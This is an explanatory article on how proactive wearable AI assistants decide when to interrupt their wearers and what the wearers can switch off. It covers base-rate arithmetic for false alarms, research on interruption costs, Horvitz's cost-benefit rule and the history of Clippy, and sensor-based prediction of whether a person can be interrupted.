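# When a wearable AI assistant should interrupt, and how its user controls what it senses

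## How a wearable assistant comes to speak unprompted

A wearable AI assistant is software that works through a worn device, such as a watch, earpiece, glasses or pendant. Most assistants answer when asked. A proactive assistant also offers help or acts without being asked at that moment. It relies on context, meaning what the system infers about the wearer's location, activity, company and bodily state. For example, a watch might offer to call an ambulance after a hard fall. *Pro$^2$Assist* (2026) describes a research system that uses augmented-reality glasses to follow a wearer through a long task and display guidance for the next step.

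Shipments of smart glasses without displays rose 210% from 2023 to 2024, then more than doubled again in 2025, according to market figures cited in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who builds a proactive assistant for such a device has to decide when an interruption is useful enough to justify disturbing the wearer, and how much of the assistant's behavior the wearer can change.

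### From the stove to the ear

Suppose someone frying onions goes to answer the phone in the next room and leaves the pan on a lit burner. They are wearing glasses with a camera, microphones, a motion sensor and small speakers near the ears. Five things have to happen before the glasses give a useful warning.

First, the sensors record. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve products released between 2023 and 2026, most with a 12-megapixel camera, three to six microphones and a motion sensor. Most commercial glasses have batteries of 200 to 300 milliamp-hours, less than a twentieth of a typical phone's capacity, so they can't run continuous video analysis by a large model for a whole day.

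That limit shapes the second step, in which detectors turn sensor data into judgements such as "has fallen" or "burner on, nobody near it". In several products, a low-power chip monitors motion and sound while the main processor sleeps, and the most demanding processing happens on a company's servers. *From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026) recommends the same layering, with small detectors running all the time to pick out the moments that need a larger model. In the kitchen, the motion sensor might register that the wearer has walked away. This wakes the camera software, which finds a flame in the last few frames and sends them to the larger model. But if the first detector does not fire, the larger model never receives those frames.

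Third, the assistant applies a rule to decide whether to speak. Detectors usually produce a score, say 0.8 for "unattended burner", and the simplest rule interrupts whenever the score passes a threshold. But a correct detection can still be a poor reason to speak. The wearer may have left a stock to simmer on purpose, or someone else may be minding the stove. Yuan and colleagues therefore separate the trigger, which marks a moment when help may be relevant, from the decision to intervene, which can end in action, a question or silence. Zhang and colleagues want that decision to weigh whether help is necessary, how long it will stay useful, and whether its expected benefit outweighs the disruption. Microsoft's alerting systems already made this last comparison explicitly in the 1990s.

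Fourth, the assistant delivers the message by speech, text or vibration. Speech from open-ear speakers leaves the eyes free, but an extractor fan can drown it out and other people may overhear it. Text on a lens can be reread, but it can distract the wearer or wash out in bright light. A vibration is discreet but carries almost no information. Speech is the obvious choice for a warning about a pan on a flame. A line of text might be enough for step six of a recipe, and *Pro$^2$Assist* relies mainly on the display, with audio as an alternative.

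Finally, the wearer reacts, and the software can use that reaction in later decisions. A dismissal is easy to misinterpret. The wearer who dismisses the stove warning may mean that the burner is off, that they already knew it was on, or that they are on the phone. Only the first is a detector error. Software that treats all three the same way could stop warning about stoves because the wearer once dismissed a warning while deliberately leaving a burner on to make stock.

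Errors at one stage also affect later stages. Gao and colleagues describe a test of Satori, a headset assistant that guides people through tasks such as making coffee and confirms progress before moving on. When its software missed a hand movement, participants got errors and repeated requests for confirmation. This feels like nagging to the wearer, but changing when or how the assistant speaks would not fix it because the fault is in perception.

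### Four outcomes, and why rare events are hard

A decision point is any moment when the system chooses whether to interrupt. An interruption is warranted if the wearer needed help, and a false alarm if the wearer did not need or want it. Silence is a missed moment if the wearer needed help; otherwise it is warranted silence. Designers see false alarms in their complaint logs but mostly do not see missed moments, because the wearer received no prompt to complain about.

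Several measures summarise how a system does:

- **Precision** is the share of interruptions that were warranted.
- **Recall** is the share of moments needing help at which the system did interrupt.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of moments *not* needing help at which it interrupted anyway.
- **The base rate** is the share of all decision points at which the wearer really needs help.

The false-alarm rate and precision sound like two views of the same thing. They can differ enormously, and the base rate is the reason.

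Take a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. Those are invented numbers, but they describe what sounds like a good detector. Let it face 1,000 decision points a day, roughly one per waking minute, and let 5 of them call for help of some kind. On an average day it produces:

| | Help needed (5) | Help not needed (995) |
|---|---|---|
| **System interrupts** | 4.5 warranted interruptions | 49.75 false alarms |
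| **System stays silent** | 0.5 missed moments | 945.25 warranted silences |

Over a sixteen-hour day, the system raises about 50 false alarms, or one every nineteen minutes, and gives 4 or 5 useful prompts. Its precision is 4.5 / 54.25, or 8%, so eleven in twelve interruptions are mistakes. Accuracy is a poor measure here because so few decision points call for a prompt. The system makes the right choice at 95% of decision points, but glasses that never spoke would score 99.5%.

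In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

When the base rate is tiny, unwarranted interruptions far outnumber warranted ones unless the false-alarm rate is tiny too. To make even half of the interruptions warranted at 90% recall, the designer in this example would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45%.

One easier fix, and the usual one, is to raise the threshold for speaking. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and recall to 60%. The wearer then gets about 5 false alarms and 3 useful prompts a day, which is far more bearable, but the assistant misses 2 of the 5 moments when the wearer needs help. That trade is probably worth making for a forgotten umbrella and probably not for a pan of hot oil, so a single threshold for every kind of prompt makes little sense.

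The other way to raise precision is to run the detector less often. If a simple check first confirms that a burner is lit and the wearer has left the room, and similar checks guard the other kinds of help, the 1,000 decision points might shrink to 50 that still include all 5 real needs. The original detector would then give 4.5 useful prompts against 2.25 false alarms, a precision of 67%. That figure is a little optimistic, because the 45 harmless cases that pass the checks are those that most resemble real trouble, and the detector will likely do worse on them than on an average minute of the day. Still, precision rises without any improvement to the detector. The same arithmetic applies to real products such as the Apple Watch, with its alerts for falls, crashes and heart conditions.

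The four outcomes leave out timing. Zhang and colleagues want evaluators to count premature and late interventions separately from missed and unnecessary ones. Otherwise, a stove warning that arrives after the oil has caught fire would count as a success.

### What an interruption costs

Fifty false alarms a day matter only if each one does the user some harm. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured the harm done by interruptions for decades, mostly in people at desks.

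In Bailey and Konstan's *On the need for attention-aware systems* (2006), fifty people did computer tasks of about half a minute each, such as adding four-digit numbers, counting words or filling in a form. Now and then a second task appeared, which was either reading a news summary or making a stock-market decision. It covered the screen about midway through a task for half the participants and appeared between tasks for the other half. Both groups did the same work, and only the timing differed.

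Participants who were interrupted during a task took from 3% (form-filling) to 27% (counting) longer to complete it, not including the time spent on the interruption itself. The group that got the extra work between tasks did not slow down. Mid-task interruptions were also 31% to 106% more annoying, depending on the task, and anxiety rose by 11.7 points over the session, compared with 6.3 in the other group, on a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. Bailey and Konstan conclude that delaying a message for a few seconds, until the person is between tasks, removes much of the harm. Such a delay suits a recipe prompt better than an urgent warning about a grease fire.

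People in the mid-task group made twice as many errors, about two per ten tasks instead of one, but they made just as many on the tasks that nothing had interrupted. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expect an interruption keep some attention free for it. If so, an assistant that might speak at any moment takes up some of its wearer's attention even while it is silent. *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance in interrupted and uninterrupted multistep tasks* (Radović, 2026) reports a recent experiment that is consistent with this. People who faced frequent interruptions got better at resuming, but the group with the most interruptions became slower on tasks that ran undisturbed.

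Even short interruptions can disrupt at least one kind of work, which matters for a warning like "the pan is still on" that takes two seconds, compared with about twenty for reading a news summary. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) taught 300 students a cycle of seven steps, each with its own small decision, and interrupted them about every six steps to have them type a few characters. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which students lost their place in the sequence, and interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled it. Other kinds of mistake did not increase. Cooking is also a sequence of steps, but these results may not carry over to it directly. People rarely go wrong in routine jobs like making coffee, and double a very small error rate is still small. The students also had to type a reply, whereas a spoken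 warning needs none.

Not every experiment finds that interruptions slow people down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people play a personnel manager answering batches of emails while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged every two minutes. Excluding the time spent on the supervisor's questions, people finished an interrupted batch in about 20.5 minutes and an undisturbed one in 22.8, with no more errors. When interrupted, they wrote slightly shorter emails and reported more stress (about 9.3 against 6.9 on a 20-point scale), frustration, time pressure and effort. On this evidence, people can make up the time lost to interruptions, but they find the work more stressful.

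Lost seconds are a poor measure of the harm an interruption does. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*, reports a study in which a phone notification disrupted concentration for about seven seconds. At that rate, the 50 false alarms in the worked example would take up less than six minutes a day, and few people would buy or return the glasses over that. The larger danger is that people stop tolerating the interruptions. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) lists annoyed users uninstalling the app among the effects of badly managed notifications. A wearer who silences the glasses after the fortieth false alarm also loses the one warning about the pan, and that loss should be counted as part of the harm the false alarms do.

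### What the wearer can switch off

The settings determine whether an annoyed wearer loses all of the assistant's functions. A wearer might want to control the sensors, the detectors, the interventions or the stored data. Products often don't distinguish clearly between these four, and a button marked "off" may act on any one of them.

Control over interventions covers what the assistant says, how often and through which channel. The wearer might ask for a vibration instead of speech during meals, or for one stove warning and no repeats. This is the mildest kind of control, and it doesn't affect what the assistant senses or infers, so a muted assistant can still film the kitchen and draw conclusions about it.

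Control over detectors goes further, because it lets the wearer stop a particular inference. Someone may want the stove warning but not want software to estimate their stress. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a system adapts to signs of workload or confusion, the wearer should be able to see which cue caused the change and disable that inference alone. Some evidence suggests that people want this sort of access. Gao and colleagues describe a field study in which thirty people, most of them for five days, wore glasses that tracked their surroundings and bodily signals. Many asked for explanations and manual control.

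Switching off a sensor is much less selective, because it affects every feature that uses that sensor. One camera may feed the stove detector, a reader for small print, a finder for lost keys and the recipe guide. Closing its shutter stops all four, including the one the wearer bought the glasses for. A detector that combines picture and sound might carry on with sound alone and make more mistakes. The designer can instead have it shut down, or have it tell the wearer that it is working without the camera.

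The blunter sensor control is sometimes necessary, though, because disabling the stress detector does not stop the camera. Its footage remains available to every other detector, including any that the maker adds later. In a changing room, or in front of a guest who objects to being filmed, only turning off the camera is enough. The guest can see that a shutter is closed, but would have to take a software setting on trust, and has no reason to do so for a device they never chose.

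None of these switches affects what has already been recorded, so stored data needs its own controls. Zhang and colleagues propose that wearers be able to delete memories by item, person, place, period or category, and that corrections carry through to every summary and preference the system has derived from the original. Without the second measure, a wearer could delete all the video of their kitchen while the system kept a note that they tend to forget the stove.

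## Microsoft's alerting systems and the cost-benefit rule for interrupting

In the 1990s, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research developed a way to calculate when a program should interrupt its user. Their programs handled spreadsheets and email on desktop computers, but the calculation requires only the probability that the user wants help and an estimate of how good or bad each outcome would be. It therefore applies just as well to a wearable assistant deciding whether to mention a pan on a stove. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, still presented Horvitz's 1999 version to students in 2026 as the "foundational framework" for proactive systems. ProMemAssist, a research system for smart glasses, scores its prompts with its own utility formula.

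### Lumière and the "bother me less" slider

The Lumière project began in 1993 as an attempt to work out when someone using Excel was stuck. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early experiment in which people worked through spreadsheet tasks while Excel experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed advice. The participants believed the advice came from an experimental help system that was following their progress.

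The experts could often identify what a user was trying to do, but they were usually unsure. Bad advice turned out to be harmful, because users took it seriously and began trying out whatever feature it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed right, and gave more advice based on the same guess. Software that learns from its user's reactions can make the same mistake, since people may follow a suggestion only because they assume there was a reason for it. With practice, the experts became more cautious about giving advice.

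The prototype replaced the experts with a Bayesian network, a model that links possible causes to observable signs through probabilities. Searching through several menus, undoing a command and pausing after a burst of activity each raised the probability that the user would welcome help. A pause is weak evidence because the user may just be distracted, so the network included distraction as another possible cause. It covered about 40 kinds of problem.

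When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, a small window appeared with a suggestion. The window also had a slider, which Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* describes as running from "bother me less" to "bother me more", so an annoyed user could change the threshold right there without finding a settings menu. If the user ignored the window, it closed with the words "Sorry for the Bother", and the software offered no further help until its best guess about the problem changed.

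### Deriving the threshold

A slider lets users choose a threshold but doesn't help them work out a good one. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives the threshold from the value of each possible outcome. Its example is LookOut, a program that scanned each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or schedule a meeting. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

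The user either wants this or does not, and LookOut either acts or stays silent. Horvitz gives each of the four outcomes a utility, a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The scores below are invented:

| | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| **LookOut acts** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **LookOut stays silent** | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Silence scores 0.4 when the user wants the calendar because they then have to find the date and type in the appointment by hand. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the calendar, the expected utilities are:

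acting = 1.0*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*)

staying silent = 0.4*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*)

These are equal when *p* is 0.4. Above that, acting is the better bet. To put it generally, let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants help (1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6) and C the cost of acting when the user does not (1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4). Acting is better when *p* × B is greater than (1 − *p*) × C, which gives

threshold = C / (B + C)

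The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. If one useful prompt does as much good as *n* false alarms do harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + *n*). The imaginary kitchen detector with 8% precision raised about eleven false alarms for every useful prompt, so by this rule its prompts are worth making only if one useful prompt outweighs about eleven false alarms.

If the user is absorbed in other work, an unwanted calendar window does more harm. Lowering its score from 0.6 to 0.1 raises C to 0.9 and the threshold to 0.6. Being rushed has the opposite effect in Horvitz's account, because missing wanted help does more harm. If the score for silence when help is wanted drops from 0.4 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 0.31. For someone who is both absorbed and rushed, the threshold is 0.5. A sensor that detects only that the user is "busy" therefore doesn't provide enough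 information to decide which way to move the threshold.

LookOut could also ask. A question is usually less disruptive than an unwanted action and less useful than a wanted one. Say asking scores 0.85 if the user wants the calendar and 0.9 if not. Comparing it with silence, the benefit is 0.45 and the cost 0.1, so asking wins once *p* passes 0.1 / 0.55, or 0.18. Acting gains 0.15 over asking when the user wants the calendar and loses 0.3 when they do not, so acting wins once *p* passes 0.3 / 0.45, or 0.67. The single threshold has become two:

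| | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary moment** | below 0.18 | 0.18 to 0.67 | above 0.67 |
| **User absorbed in other work** | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.80 | above 0.80 |

The second row assumes that an unwanted question scores 0.7 and an unwanted action 0.1. The middle range would disappear if questions were almost as disruptive as actions. They could easily be with a spoken assistant, since asking "Do you want a reminder about the stove?" interrupts the wearer about as much as the reminder would.

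The rule also needs *p* to be an accurate probability, and LookOut's training data could distort it. Horvitz trained the classifier on about 500 emails that called for the calendar and 500 that did not. In an inbox where only one message in twenty calls for the calendar, a classifier trained on that even split will overestimate *p* unless the designer corrects for the base rate. Without that correction, a message scored at 0.67 would have about a 10% chance of needing the calendar, and LookOut would act when it should not.

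Even a wanted appointment window is a nuisance if it covers an email the user is still reading. Horvitz timed how long several people spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that the delay rose with the message's length and then levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to decide how long to wait before acting. Users could also have it learn their own timing or set a fixed delay. They could replace the default utilities, set the two thresholds directly, or choose a manual mode in which a red check mark on an icon showed when LookOut would otherwise have acted. Horvitz did not test whether people were better off with the cost-benefit rule than with a simpler one.

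### Priorities and the cost of delay

LookOut's calculation treats silence as the end of the matter. With email, the user will normally see the message sooner or later, so what an alert saves is the delay. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), build this into the rule for Priorities, a family of programs that ranked incoming email and decided whether to announce it:

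value of an alert now = expected loss per minute of delay × expected minutes until the user would look anyway

cost of an alert now = the cost of that alert in each state of attention, weighted by the probability that the user is in that state

Priorities should interrupt when the value exceeds the cost.

Suppose an urgent message loses 20 cents of value for each minute it goes unread, an ordinary one loses 1 cent, and a new message has a 30% chance of being urgent. Its expected loss is 6.7 cents a minute. If the user is likely to check their inbox in 20 minutes, an alert now is worth $1.34. There is a 60% chance that they are concentrating, in which case an alert would cost them $3, and a 40% chance that they are browsing, in which case it would cost 50 cents. The expected cost of $2 exceeds the alert's value, so the message should wait. If the user were not going to check for an hour, the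 same alert would be worth $4.02 and should go ahead, so alerts are worth less to people who check their email often.

The researchers estimated urgency with a classifier trained on about 1,500 messages that a person had sorted into high and low priority. It used clues such as whether the message had gone to the user alone, whether it contained a direct question, and phrases like "as soon as possible". To estimate the user's attention, they built a Bayesian network by hand. It combined the user's calendar, typing and mouse activity, the program in use and sounds in the office to infer states such as writing, being in a meeting or travelling. They estimated the time until the next inbox check from how often the user looked without prompting. People had to supply the remaining numbers, which were the loss per minute and the cost of an alert in each state.

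The published evidence covers only the program's urgency estimates. One of the researchers scored the urgency of 200 emails received over three days, and the scores correlated at 0.9 with the program's estimates. The correlation is strong, but it comes from a single judge who had helped design the system. The version that Microsoft distributed widely to its staff ranked mail by urgency and could, for example, forward important messages to a pager. Only a testbed called Priorities-Attend applied the full rule, and the team was still working out how to assess interruption costs.

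Horvitz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a steady loss per minute is also a simplification. A message about a meeting loses most of its value before the meeting starts and little afterwards. Delaying an alert about unattended oil might do no harm for several minutes and then let a fire destroy the kitchen.

A program that assigns a dollar cost to delay can do more than speak now or stay silent. It can bundle messages. Three messages worth 80 cents each do not individually justify a $2 interruption, but together they are worth $2.40, which might cover the cost of one slightly longer alert. To reduce disruptions, the program can also hold a message until a better moment or a fixed deadline, whichever comes first. This is called bounded deferral. Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues (2003) describe it as an option for phones and other small devices in the Notification Platform. That system,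 a successor to Priorities, calculated the net dollar value of sending each message to each device with each kind of alert. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) reports experiments with bounded deferral.

### What went wrong with Clippy

The Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97 descended from Lumière. It was an animated character, by default a paper clip, and soon became known as Clippy. It used Bayesian models to guess what help a user needed, but only when the user asked, according to the 1998 Lumière paper. It kept no lasting record of the user's skill, considered only the most recent actions, and left out Lumière's mechanism for offering help when the probability or expected utility was high enough. Clippy's unprompted appearances came from what Horvitz calls a "relatively simple rule-based system" that the Office team had added. He writes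 that the researchers worried at the time that it would distract people.

Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, gives a different account in his memoir *Hardcore Software*. He writes that the AI approach "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands for the software to guess well, and he was hurt when a Microsoft researcher later blamed the Office team for using too little of the technology. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Sinofsky mainly criticizes the quality of the guesses, while Horvitz criticizes the decision to offer them. An earlier post on Microsoft's site, *More about learning from the past*, signed "Steven", describes the shipped Assistant as suggesting help based on recent actions when the user clicked on it, which is consistent with the Lumière paper.

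When someone typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return, Clippy announced that they seemed to be writing a letter. This was its best-known interruption, and Sinofsky calls it "the mistake". Clippy was probably right about the letter nearly every time, but *p* in Horvitz's rule is the probability that the user wants help, and most people who start a letter know how to continue. If one in twenty wanted help, *p* would be 0.05, which in the LookOut example is too low even to justify asking the user a question. Accepting the offer opened a complicated series of options that mostly went unused, so the benefit, *B*, was also small, which raises the threshold further.

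Clippy is therefore weak evidence against the rule, because Microsoft shipped it without the rule. Clippy might still have failed with it. Nobody tested Lumière's version on millions of ordinary users, and if experts watching the screen were often unsure what a user needed, Sinofsky may be right that 1997 software stood little chance. Timing may not have been the only problem. Swartz found in *Why People Hate the Paperclip* that an assistant's appearance, manners and even its label can change how people respond, so a bare text box with the same bad timing might have annoyed fewer people.

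Users also disagreed about the Assistant. A former member of its team, in a comment on *Hardcore Software*, recalls visiting an investment bank where the head of technology was furious about Clippy but all the support staff had the Assistant switched on and customized. One setting could not have suited both the head of technology and the support staff. Sinofsky describes letting users turn the Assistant off as a "very difficult decision". Fortune (2016) reports that Microsoft had disabled it by default by 2001.

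### Who decides what an interruption costs

The investment bank example illustrates the main difficulty with the rule, which is that its answer is right only for the utilities it is given, and those are matters of opinion. Horvitz notes that any threshold a designer or user directly chooses implies some set of utilities. Almost any amount of interrupting also looks rational under some set of utilities, so using the rule doesn't guarantee that a product interrupts sensibly.

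In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible estimated the cost of interruptions by asking users how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of disruption in each state of attention. They report that people were comfortable answering. But the method can require many answers. One of their examples has eight states of attention and six kinds of alert, so it needs 48 prices. As an alternative, they had people watch a video of themselves at work, label each stretch as a high-, medium- or low-cost time to interrupt, and price only those three levels for each kind of alert.

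In *BusyBody* (2004), Horvitz, Koch and Apacible instead had the software ask people from time to time how interruptible they felt and build a personal model from the answers. This records how people feel at the time, but the questions are themselves interruptions, and the answers measure only how disruptive an interruption would be, not how useful the help would be. Outside Microsoft, Hui and Boutilier, in *Who's Asking For Help?* (2006), treated users' preferences about being helped as uncertain and modelled them along with users' needs.

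All these methods can underestimate C if they assess each false alarm separately and ignore the useful warnings a wearer misses after getting annoyed and switching off the assistant. A designer can account for this by making C rise with each recent false alarm, but the formula doesn't do so automatically.

The company that makes the assistant usually chooses the values used to decide when to interrupt, and those values apply unless the user changes them. Horvitz states that software should act only when acting has greater expected value for the user than doing nothing. LookOut's users could overwrite its utilities, and users of the Notification Platform could adjust preset costs with sliders. Microsoft's later guidelines for human-AI interaction likewise call for services that people can easily dismiss.

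This matters most when the maker profits from the interruption itself, for instance because a prompt advertises something or raises a usage figure that managers watch. If the maker adds its own gain, M, every time the assistant speaks, the threshold becomes (C − M) / (B + C). With B at 0.6 and C at 0.4, as in the LookOut example, an M of 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2. Prompts made at probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4 then leave the user worse off on average. If M reaches 0.4, the threshold is zero and the assistant speaks at every opportunity. The user sees only that it talks a lot, and could easily blame a poor detector.

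A slider like Lumière's is a partial defence because it lets the user set the threshold, regardless of the utilities the maker prefers. But the maker still controls the estimate of *p*, and inflating it has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Users can roughly check for this. If the threshold is 0.4 and the probabilities are accurate, at least four in ten prompts should be welcome over the long run. A wearer who welcomes only one in ten has good reason to distrust the estimates, whether the detector is bad or the maker is inflating them to sell something.

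## Predicting from sensors whether a person can be interrupted

Horvitz's rule needs an estimate of how disruptive an interruption would be right now, which depends heavily on what the person is doing. Priorities made this estimate using a network that its designers had built by hand. In the early 2000s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to learn how to make it from data. They recorded people at work, asked them at random moments how interruptible they were, and looked for sensor readings that predicted the answers. Other researchers put the sensors on the body instead of in the office. All of them wanted to predict availability, meaning whether someone could attend to an interruption now without much disruption. To score their predictions, they also needed ground truth, a record of whether the person really was available, which was hard to get.

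### Four offices and forty observers

*Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, by Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues, reported the first results in 2003. Four university administrators worked for 14 to 22 days with a camera and a microphone in their offices. About twice an hour, they were prompted over a loudspeaker to rate their interruptibility from 1 (highly interruptible) to 5 (highly non-interruptible). The study produced 602 hours of recordings and 672 ratings. Participants could pause the recording by pressing a single key, and could have earlier recordings destroyed.

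The team did not yet know which sensors would be worth building, so they simulated them. Human assistants watched the five minutes before each rating and noted, for every 15-second stretch, events that a sensor could plausibly detect, such as talking, typing, a phone call or a visitor. A learning program used these notes to separate the ratings of 5 from the others. Since 32% of the ratings were 5, a program that always guessed "interruptible" would have been right 68% of the time. The best model was right 78.1% of the time.

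The two kinds of error are more informative than the accuracy. Participants gave a rating of 5, the least interruptible, at 215 of the 672 moments, and the model recognized 118 of them. A phone that rang only when the model predicted "interruptible" would have rung at 504 moments, and 97 of those rings would have been badly timed. That is 19% of its rings, compared with 32% for a phone that always rings. This is an improvement, but the phone would have held back 50 acceptable calls and still rung at 45% of the moments when people least wanted it to.

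Hudson and colleagues also built a version that predicted the full 1-to-5 rating, so that users could choose how cautious the software should be without retraining it. Interrupting at a predicted 4 or below gave 70 badly timed interruptions and 99 unnecessary delays. The most cautious setting that still allowed interruptions cut badly timed ones to about 2% of all decisions, but it held back so many acceptable interruptions that accuracy fell to 40%, far below that of the constant guess.

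In 2005, Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues tested how well people judge interruptibility, in a longer paper also titled *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*. They showed 40 observers clips of the same administrators, each lasting 15 or 30 seconds, and asked them to rate each scene as if they were about to walk in. The observers separated the 5s from the rest with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for always guessing the same answer on those clips. On the full five-point scale, they matched the administrator's own rating 30.7% of the time, barely above chance, and the most confident observers did no better than the others.

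The observers also tended to overestimate how interruptible the administrator was. Their ratings were higher than the administrator's own in half of all cases and lower in only 19%. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that people who want to interrupt tend to see others as free. If so, people who want to send prompts are a poor choice to label an assistant's training data.

With a better choice of inputs, the model's accuracy rose to 82.4%, significantly above the observers'. Most of the gain over the baseline came from a single simulated sensor that registered whether anyone in the office was talking. That sensor alone gave 75.9% accuracy, statistically indistinguishable from the observers' result. It is so informative because it picks up phone calls, meetings and visitors. Adding phone, keyboard and mouse use and the time of day raised the accuracy to 79.2% without any camera.

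The 82.4% accuracy is probably a little high, because the program chose its ten inputs from almost 500 by checking which ones improved accuracy on these same ratings, and all four administrators supplied both training and test data. Prediction would be harder in the office of someone whose data wasn't used in training. It would be harder still on a street or a bus with a speech detector, because most of the talking there has nothing to do with the wearer.

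### Real sensors and quieter jobs

Fogarty, Hudson and Lai, in *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (2004), replaced the simulated sensors with working ones. They studied ten employees of a corporate research laboratory, using a microphone, switches on the door and the phone, motion detectors, and software that logged computer activity. From 975 ratings, a model for the whole group reached 79.5% accuracy against a baseline of 70.1%. Separate models for each kind of worker did better:

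| Group | Constant guess | All sensors | Without the microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two managers | 70.3% | 87.7% | 81.6% |
| Five researchers | 68.0% | 81.1% | 78.9% |
| Three interns in shared offices | 73.6% | 80.1% | 80.1% |

The best predictor for the managers was whether the phone was off the hook. For the researchers, it was recent talking, and the second best was mouse activity in a programming tool. The interns' model measured talking only over half-hour periods, presumably because a short burst of speech could come from the person at the next desk.

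The last column matters for user control because a manager who refused the microphone would lose six points of accuracy, while an intern would lose nothing. A product could measure this loss for each user and show it next to the microphone switch. The software logged only the start and stop times of sounds from the microphone, apart from a ten-second recording of each spoken rating.

Detecting speech does little to help determine whether someone concentrating in silence can be interrupted. Fogarty, Ko and colleagues studied that case in *Examining Task Engagement in Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (2005). They had 20 programmers spend 70 minutes repairing and extending a drawing program. About every three minutes an icon flashed, and the programmers could wait as long as they liked before clicking on it. Clicking brought up a two-digit multiplication problem to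 solve without paper.

The study used the delay before a person clicked as the ground truth, so nobody had to provide ratings. The 475 delays fell into three clusters, averaging about 2, 7 and 43 seconds. Using only events inside the programming tool, a model distinguished immediate responses from delayed ones with 71.8% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for always guessing the same answer. Recent editing was the strongest predictor, since people tended to finish the edit before they clicked.

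The model's output was a probability, and the team tried two thresholds for calling a programmer interruptible:

| Threshold | Interruptible moments recognized | Busy moments recognized | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.617 | 74.8% | 67.5% | 71.8% |
| 0.372 | 90.0% | 45.7% | 71.6% |

Accuracy is practically the same in both rows, but the two thresholds would feel quite different to the user. An assistant using the lower threshold would interrupt at more than half of the busy moments, and one using the higher threshold would interrupt at about a third.

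Given these error rates, Fogarty and colleagues advise against treating the estimate as final. They recommend a negotiated interruption, in which the software starts with a cue that the person can ignore for a while, such as the flashing icon. They also explain that a manual do-not-disturb switch does not solve the problem, because people using an earlier phone system forgot to turn it off so often that callers stopped believing the do-not-disturb status.

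### Waiting for the wearer to move

Few of these clues are available to a wearable outside an office, where there is no desk phone or keyboard to monitor. In *Using Context-Aware Computing to Reduce the Perceived Burden of Interruptions*, Ho and Intille (2005) waited to interrupt until the wearer sat down, stood up or started walking, which is simpler than predicting availability. They reasoned that a change of physical activity often marks a change of task. Bailey and Konstan had found that interrupting people at desktop computers does less harm between tasks.

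Twenty-five people each wore two small motion sensors for one workday and carried a handheld computer that classified their movements as sitting, standing or walking. The computer registered a change only after 10 seconds of the old activity and 3 of the new one, so standing briefly before walking did not count. Every 10 to 20 minutes it chimed, either at such a change or at a random time, and prompted the participant to rate from 1 to 5 how receptive they were to a phone call or a reminder. Participants could mute the device for up to an hour.

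Participants were more receptive to prompts at activity changes than to prompts at random times. The device did not predict anything, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with the Carnegie Mellon results. The evidence is stronger in one respect, though, because each participant experienced both kinds of timing on the same day, which allows a direct comparison between a usable rule and no rule.

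The rule has exceptions. Ho and Intille point out that a person may stand up and walk to the end of a long room to give a presentation. The rule would also deliver a reminder hours late to someone who sits still all afternoon, unless the designer added a deadline, as in bounded deferral.

Ho and Intille list eleven factors that affect how burdensome an interruption feels, including the usefulness of the message, the person's emotional state, the people nearby and the number of recent interruptions. Two motion sensors measure very few of these directly. Body sensors seem to offer a way to estimate emotional state.

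### Availability from heart, breath and skin

Much of the work on body sensors comes from health research, where a system might prompt a stressed person to do a breathing exercise. Researchers call this a just-in-time intervention. The prompt is worth sending only if the person can act on it at that moment, and people under stress are often busy.

Sarker, Sharmin and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the availability of users to engage in just-in-time intervention*, used heart, breathing and movement sensors to predict people's availability in daily life. Their model was 74.7% accurate when trained and tested on data from the same people. It was 77.9% accurate when tested on each person after training only on the others, so the patterns it had learned carry over to new users. People were least available at work and while driving, and most available when walking outside.

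The useful predictors were location, mood, type of activity, stress, time and day of the week. A phone alone can supply several of these, so the result is weaker evidence for using heart and breathing sensors than the headline figure suggests.

Prompto, a memory-training assistant that Chan and colleagues presented in 2020, prompted the user only when skin and heart signals indicated low mental load. ProMemAssist, the smart-glasses system, estimates mental load less directly, from a camera and microphone. But a person with low mental load may still be unavailable. A driver on an empty road may have attention to spare at a bad time for a quiz, and someone bored in a meeting cannot start a memory exercise aloud.

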